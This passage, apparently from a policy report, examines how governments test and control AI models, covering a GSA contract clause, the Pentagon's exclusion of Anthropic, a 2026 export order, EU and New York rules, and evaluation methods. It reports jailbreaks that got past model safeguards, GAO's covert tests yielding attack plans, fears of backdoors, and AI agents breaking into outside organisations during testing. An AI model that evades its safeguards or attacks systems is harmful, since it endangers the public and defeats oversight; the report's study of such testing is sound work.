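| The government may run automated assessments of the model | Nothing; the agency decides | The agency |
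| The government may suspend use at any time | Nothing; the agency decides | Nobody has to |
| The contractor must report certain harmful changes within seven days | A change that "materially" worsens the model | Mainly the model's developer |
| The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate | A sign that the contractor or developer was careless | Mainly the developer, from its records |

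#### Automated assessments

An agency may assess a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. In practice this probably means asking the model many questions and grading the answers, which requires only the access the agency already has as a customer.

Suppliers may not know what the tests are. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June 2026 draft let the government run tests unannounced on its own benchmarks and required it to reveal a benchmark only when it cited biased AI as grounds for action against the contractor. The software industry association BSA asked for widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". Secrecy is useful because a developer can train a model to do well on questions it has seen.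 But a supplier that knows neither the method nor the pass mark cannot tell what it has agreed to deliver. GSA could meet both concerns by publishing the method and pass mark but keeping the questions secret, as examination boards do.

Some of these properties are harder to grade than others. An agency can mark an answer about a tax deadline right or wrong, but it would need to define "unsolicited ideological content" before it could grade an answer for it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who wanted the government to test for bias, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and that it could mean very different things to different people. Without a written standard, two agencies could test the same model, reach opposite results and both be within their rights.

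#### Suspension

The June draft let an agency suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The final clause drops that condition, so the agency no longer has to identify a fault. This makes the right easier to use in an emergency, when waiting for proof could be dangerous. It also gives officials less reason to investigate, because they can suspend a model without evidence.

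Ending a contract for cause costs the contractor more, because it may have to pay for removing the system, up to 25 per cent of the affected order, or $500,000 on an order of $2 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft had left the contracting officer to set a cap and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem first. An agency therefore needs no evidence to stop using the model, but to recover the removal costs it will probably need evidence that would hold up in a dispute.

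#### Notice of changes

The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or makes the model less capable or less truthful. This is self-attestation, because the contractor decides whether the change was material. A contractor that resells another company's model may not know that anything has changed, and a developer that does not measure truthfulness after an update will not know whether it has a decline to report.

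The chance to compare the old and new versions is a more useful protection. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the June draft required contractors to make reasonable efforts to let the government use a new model alongside the old one for 30 days after a major update and 15 days after a minor one. The final clause also combines notice of a change with access to the successor and tests by the buyer. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy this structure.

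Suppose the old model answers 5 per cent of an agency's factual questions wrongly and the new one 6 per cent. If the agency draws a separate random set of questions for each version, it needs about 4,200 in each set before that gap reaches two standard errors. With 500 in each set, it could reliably detect only gaps of about three percentage points or more. A computer can run 4,200 questions quickly, so most of the work is writing questions with known answers, which the agency can do before the update arrives. It would still have to decide whether one extra error in every hundred answers is "material".

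#### Reasonable efforts at accuracy

The fourth provision concerns the contractor's conduct. A model can give a wrong answer even if its developer took reasonable care, so a list of errors does not prove a breach. The best evidence would be the developer's training and testing records. An agency can request some of these, because contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles".

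Those principles come from a July 2025 executive order that limits agencies to models that follow them. GSA removed the list of principles and most references to it after two rounds of comments. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah" and called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still read the new wording broadly to force a political agenda on a supplier, but with less latitude than under the earlier drafts.

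#### What the industry won

Companies had about two weeks to comment on the first draft, released in March 2026. GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and held the clause back from the next update of its standard contracts, according to Hogan Lovells' *Comments on GSA’s proposed AI clause due March 20, 2026*. More than 75 comments followed over the summer. Palantir, which sells data software to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

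Companies got much of what they wanted on costs, intellectual property and paperwork. The chip maker Nvidia had argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model’s authorship", and the final clause binds only subcontractors that handle government data. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed a narrower licence for the government but asked for a phased start. GSA instead made the clause effective three weeks after issuing it.

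Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that large technology companies also feared the June draft might exclude open-source AI. Under the final version, contractors need not pass the rules on foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models, whose code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can inspect. A model whose developer publishes only the weights does not qualify. This distinction is sensible because outsiders can examine a fully open model far more thoroughly, but few of the strongest models are likely to meet the definition.

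For everything else, contractors show compliance through the terms they pass to subcontractors, the subcontractors' attestations and records of due diligence. The Pentagon had relied on similar promises for its contractors' network security, with poor results. But an agency can test a model without visiting anyone's premises, so the verification lag under this clause could be a few weeks for simple properties such as factual accuracy, if agencies use their right to test.

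### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

GSA's March draft would also have given the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. GSA backed away from this demand in June, but the Pentagon held to a similar one.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for Pentagon users always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, while negotiating over a new internal platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services.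 Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

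The Pentagon held that the government, not a company, decides how the armed forces fight within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system.

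This is a serious concern because a commander cannot negotiate with a supplier during an attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the two restrictions. Amodei had also confirmed that the company did not object to the operation.

### Exclusion in eight weeks

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would exclude the company as a supply-chain risk or compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about the model being unsafe or insecure. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

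The formal designation followed on 3 March, less than eight weeks after the January memorandum. Its legal purpose was to keep Anthropic out of national security systems. One of the two statutes behind the designation defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert such a system. Michael set out the government's whole rationale in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, after the public announcements. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might "drift", and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Britain also excluded a supplier it distrusted, Huawei, but by then its specialists had spent years documenting defects in the company's software.

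Anthropic sued in two courts because each statute required a different route, and the courts reached opposite results:

- 26 March: Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the measures before her. She wrote that they did not appear to be directed at the government's stated security interests, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.
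- 8 April: in the parallel case, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a conflict, as MeriTalk reported.
- 27 August: Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and violated the first statute. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.
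- 25 September: the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).
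- 13 October: Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. The prediction rests on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. In California, the government had appealed against the March injunction, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was also expected to appeal against the August judgment.

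The Pentagon began moving to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk, and that OpenAI's and Google's models were replacing Claude on classified networks.

### No shared test of fitness

The Pentagon had a way to check Claude. Before it approved a new model for operational use, its own staff and outside cloud companies tested the model's security and behaviour. They gave it prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. This account comes from Anthropic's evidence, but the government did not dispute it.

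Neither Michael's memorandum nor anything else in the administrative record explained why such testing would fail to find drift or hidden biases. Anthropic also showed, again without contradiction, that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A deployed Claude model stays the same until a new one replaces it, so the Pentagon's evaluators were at least testing the product that its staff would use.

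The government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery. This argument is harder to dismiss, because testing a model on a limited set of prompts can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the same worry applies to every supplier of such models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government said the difference was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin treated this as evidence of retaliation. She also noted that, the day after the designation, Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" about a contract.

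The D.C. Circuit judges gave more weight to the uncertainty itself. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas was concerned that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Letting a government refuse what it cannot check makes some sense, but if unpredictability and distrust are enough, an official can exclude almost any AI supplier without testing anything. Anthropic's petition similarly objects that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

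Anthropic did not base its case for the weapons restriction on tests of that use either. In its complaint, reposted by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), the company said it "has never tested Claude for those uses" and lacked confidence that Claude would work reliably or safely in lethal autonomous warfare. A lack of testing is a good reason not to use a model in a weapon, but it is not evidence that the model would fail, and the Pentagon could not tell from it what result would persuade Anthropic to lift the restriction.

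The two sides could have tried to agree on such a result. The Pentagon had experienced weapons testers, and Anthropic knew how its models tended to fail. A contract could have set a pre-adoption gate, barring Claude from a particular autonomous weapon until the system passed a trial that both had designed. This might not have ended the dispute, because the Pentagon objected to any supplier having a veto, and a company that helps set the pass mark has a partial veto. A trial also would not have settled the disagreement over surveillance. A model that surveils people accurately may worry Anthropic more than one that makes mistakes, and whether the law should allow such surveillance is a political question.

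Anthropic could not verify compliance with its restrictions any better than GSA can verify a contractor's reasonable efforts. The two prohibitions were purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

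## Artificial intelligence: powers over models outside procurement

A government does not have to buy an AI model to have power over it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to require a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models off for everyone. Other public powers over AI go together with quite different abilities to check it:

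| Measure | What the government may do | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | Require a licence for foreign users | The model's safeguards, but not users' nationality |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Test models that developers volunteer, but not block them | Skill at cyberattacks, on classified tests |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against large models since August 2026 | Demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, impose fines | So far, mainly what developers report |
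| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Fine employers that use unaudited hiring software | Whether an employer has posted an audit, but not whether it needed one |

### The export order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. It protected Fable 5 with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model to get past such safeguards.

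The US government had tested Fable 5 before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. The British testers had found a narrower one. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Xander Davies, who leads their attack team, as saying that it took a few hours to get answers to single malicious questions, and two more days before the model would sometimes carry out several steps of an attack. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic told Axios the company had notified the government of the launch several times without hearing an objection.

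Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. the next day officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived soon after 5 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models were offline. Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

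Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as S&P Global (2026) reported. Cyber Security News (2026) also mentions concerns from reviewers at the NSA. Four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, had asked Lutnick on 18 June for the technical evaluations behind the order and any results from comparable models. The department has apparently published neither.

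A jailbreak adds little danger if it unlocks something that weaker models do freely. Anthropic tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tested on the exploit could write it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. But administration officials said the workaround unlocked the stronger model's full abilities (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

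Anthropic had an interest in its own result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test, so the result deserves more weight than an unpublished evaluation. The British jailbreak is better evidence for the government's side because it sometimes worked over several steps, but it does not show how much an attacker would have gained.

#### A power that did not fit the danger

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Lawyers doubted that this was valid. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access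 to software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to regulate such access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a conversation with a model as a release of its technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

These doubts did not slow the order. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, and a company facing those will usually comply before contesting the order. A government can therefore get the effect of a control right in an afternoon, even when it may not legally have that right.

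The order also regulated the wrong property, users' nationality. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. In the following weeks, the company and the government worked mainly on the jailbreak. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests.

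On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach prohibited users, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 organisations, according to Bove (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, again citing an evaluation of diversion risks (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). It was not clear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

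The best-documented test came before this last step. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has summarized CAISI's view fairly, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the order. The verification lag for the safeguards was at most 18 days, and arguably zero, since American officials had helped test them before the launch. But the order regulated users' nationality, which the government never verified.

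One argument for acting first is that nobody can undo a cyberattack, while a company can switch a model back on. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But the shutdown also took the models away from people defending networks, and officials had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they intervene. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion.

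### Executive Order 14409: tests without a power to block

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which took nearly the opposite approach. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross that threshold, after consulting other officials.

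A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. Developers can decline to take part, and they can still release a model that does badly.

Agencies therefore gained a way to check models but no right to stop them, much as the test-ban network monitors explosions without a treaty in force. They can see a model before the public does, which British officials could not do with Huawei's equipment. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that developers might not take part and that the review period might be too short to identify the risks. The order also provided no new money, and the Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies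 would have to build the tests.

#### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. The order requires the tests, but not the framework, to be classified. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed the framework at the White House the next day.

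The known details come from people who attended or heard about the briefing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national-security risks, but that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Several agencies share the review, and companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. The models stay in high-security environments during the review, apparently with limits on use by the developer's own staff.

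The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, although the Chinese ones are among the models that most worry US officials. This omission may matter less than it appears to, because the NSA can download and test a published model without permission and loses only the chance to examine it before release. Smaller companies worry that customers will prefer closed models because these seem to have the government's approval.

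Critics with different views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook does not work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation, saw "a de facto licensing regime" in the making. In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), but it was still unreleased in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed unresolved questions about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

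A Semafor columnist suggested that the government has little to hide because no mature test exists yet. This is plausible for a programme that had two months and no new funding, but outsiders cannot check whether it is true. As with GSA's tests, there is good reason to keep the test questions secret, and here attackers could also learn from them. But the need to protect the questions does not justify hiding who takes part or how a company becomes a trusted partner. An NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

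#### One agency in two roles

The NSA's director has a leading role in setting the threshold and makes the final decision on which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. When the government adopted DES in the 1970s, another agency had the formal authority, while the NSA had the knowledge. The 2026 order gives both largely to the NSA. This avoids having officials approve what they do not understand, but outsiders must again rely on the NSA's word. The agency is also not neutral, because a model that is good at breaking into computers could be useful for its own spying.

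Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or those run by MITRE, act as third-party assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres have staff with security clearances and don't depend on developers' money, but much of their work comes from the Pentagon and other agencies. They would therefore be more independent of developers such as OpenAI than of agencies such as the NSA.

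#### How voluntary the tests are

The export letter made the programme look less voluntary. At the House hearing, Kessler warned that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignored the order's process, according to S&P Global. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had presented Fable 5 to Anthropic as the order's first test case. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved customers in late June. It released the model publicly on 9 July.

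A developer that refuses testing may therefore risk an export letter, though no court has confirmed that such a letter is lawful. Agreeing to testing does not rule out a letter either. Fable 5 had been through government testing, and the executive order does not tie Commerce's decisions to test results. Companies would have more reason to submit their models if a good result protected them.

### The European Union's AI Act

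The European Commission has broader and clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models itself or through outside experts. For these evaluations, it can require access to a model through the developer's interface or to its source code. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties under the Act began a year earlier, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when those duties began.

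The AI Office has fewer resources than its powers suggest. In 2025 it had a little over 125 staff, who also handled research funding and efforts to promote AI in Europe. That year it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside specialists to help test models for risks such as assistance with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Independent scientists on an official panel can alert it to dangerous models, but most of its evidence comes from developers. Those that have signed the EU's code of practice write their own safety frameworks and risk reports and send them to the office. The office learns much more from these reports than it would from a simple promise of compliance, but it has to rely on the developers' claims until somebody tests them.

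#### The first investigations

The first serious use of the new powers concerns accidents during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) revealed that the AI Office had asked both companies for more detail, including whether the attacks had hit any organisation in the EU.

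Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers were already disputing its reach in October (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption is a particular problem in OpenAI's case because, as Nolan reported, the agents involved were evaluating an unreleased model. If the exemption applies, the Commission can recall a model from 27 countries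 but cannot investigate what it does in the laboratory before release. The American programme, by contrast, gives the government early access to models but no power to recall them.

Both companies disclosed the breaches themselves, so these cases are little evidence of whether the AI Office could have discovered the breaches on its own. A developer that failed to notice a breach or kept quiet about one would be much harder to catch.

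#### Standards that arrived late

The Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring and border control. Their developers must meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and human oversight, which the Act states only in general terms. European standards bodies were to supply the detail. A developer that follows one of these harmonised standards is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

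In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and most of the work was still incomplete as the August 2026 start date for the duties approached. The EU then postponed the duties to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Congress faced a similar choice over voting machines and kept its January 2006 deadline, although no federally certified machine existed. The EU's decision to delay spares companies the cost of complying with requirements that nobody can yet test, but it leaves job applicants and borrowers without the Act's protection for at least 16 more months. It also gives companies a reason to welcome delay, and many of the experts who write the standards work for those companies.

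The Commission had proposed to start the duties once the standards and other support were ready, or at a final deadline if they were not. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have to postpone the duties once more or enforce them without being able to measure compliance. Even with standards in place, the Act will let most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

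### New York City's hiring audits

New York City already regulates one kind of high-risk system, software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since 5 July 2023. Under the law, an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

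As written, the law requires a third-party audit before an employer adopts a tool. The audit is a simple calculation. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool, though it may then be sued under ordinary discrimination law.

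Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright of Cornell University and his colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The researchers could not conclude that employers without a posted audit had broken the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its output outweighs every other factor in the decision, is the only factor, or overrules human judgement. Employers decide whether their software meets this test, and they do not have to report what they decide. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit uses no such software, has decided that a manager's opinion counts for more, or is ignoring the law.

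The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that the department had received only two complaints about such tools. When auditors made test calls about the tools to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

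Complaints are what McCubbins and Schwartz call "fire alarms", and they work poorly when a flaw is hidden. A rejected applicant rarely learns that software made the decision, and cannot see how it treated other applicants. But the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 cases instead of one, so better training and more thorough reviews would probably close much of that gap.

They would not reveal which employers use the software. The city could find out at little expense by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses software to score candidates, and for what. Employers would be reporting on themselves, but a false declaration would be a clear violation, and an inspector could check it against the employer's software contracts. At present, an employer that stays silent gives inspectors no statement to check.

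## What a government can now check about an AI model

New York's hiring auditors divide one group's selection rate by another's, which is about as simple as AI testing gets. Governments also want to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, whether it gives the public correct information, and how it will behave in untested situations. They can answer some of these questions much better than others, and the table lists the properties roughly from easiest to hardest to test.

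| Property | Usual method | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Skill on defined tasks | Questions or tasks with known answers | How much the model helps a real user |
| Factual accuracy | Questions with known answers, or expert judges | Accuracy on other subjects and in later versions |
| Political balance | Matching requests from opposing sides | Whether the definition of balance is the right one |
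| Resistance to misuse | Deliberate attacks on the safeguards | Whether a better attacker would succeed |
| Security of the model's files | Digital fingerprints and trial break-ins | Faults already in the original files, and other ways in |
| Behaviour in untested situations | Long simulated tasks and the study of past incidents | Most of what happens outside the simulations |

### Skill on defined tasks

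Testers measure skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. In July 2026 the American and British governments' AI testing institutes jointly assessed how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could carry out cyberattacks. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether a model could turn a given software vulnerability into a complete working attack. The institutes reported 95 per cent confidence intervals with the scores.

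A newer benchmark, DualChem, covers chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The company Scale AI built it in partnership with the US institute, which chose the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 leading models on the benchmark's 600 questions. The models were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Chance would move a score of 67 per cent on 600 questions by about four points either way, so the best models are clearly better than the typical one.

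Scale keeps the questions private because benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data, as GAO has noted. In July, NIST also opened an evaluation platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. A benchmark score does not measure it, because a novice may be unable to act on a correct answer and an expert may not need it. To measure uplift, researchers can randomly split people into two groups, give both the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. This takes far longer than running a benchmark, and official guidance is still at an early stage. In the US, NIST released its first draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February.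 "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

Low scores are also weaker evidence of a model's abilities than high ones, because a model that fails a task might succeed with better tools or instructions.

### Accuracy and political balance

An agency can test factual accuracy in the same way if it has questions with agreed answers. Otherwise it needs expert judges. In a European Broadcasting Union study published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20 per cent. These figures are already of little use to a buyer because the companies have since replaced the models. A tax office would also need to test answers to questions about tax, not news.

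Political balance is harder to test because somebody has to define it first. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test using 1,350 pairs of requests for similar help from opposing political positions. An AI grader judged whether the model treated both requests in a pair alike. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 per cent.

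Anthropic chose the definition and used its own model as the main grader, but it published the test so that others could repeat or change it. A model could pass while giving both sides the same wrong facts. It could also pass and still bring politics into an answer about gardening, because every request in the test was political. GSA's contract clause is partly about "unsolicited ideological content", so an agency would have to write a different test for that.

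### Resistance to misuse

A government can test a model's safeguards by attacking them. In spring 2026, GAO secretly tested the four most-used AI platforms (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini). With help from experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. All four produced feasible attack plans in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Each platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO got past them with common techniques.

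This is strong evidence that a determined user could get past the safeguards. The results can't be used to calculate a failure rate or rank the companies, because GAO tested each platform on only one scenario. GAO also measured neither uplift nor how many less persistent people would have given up after the first refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models by the date of the report, 16 October.

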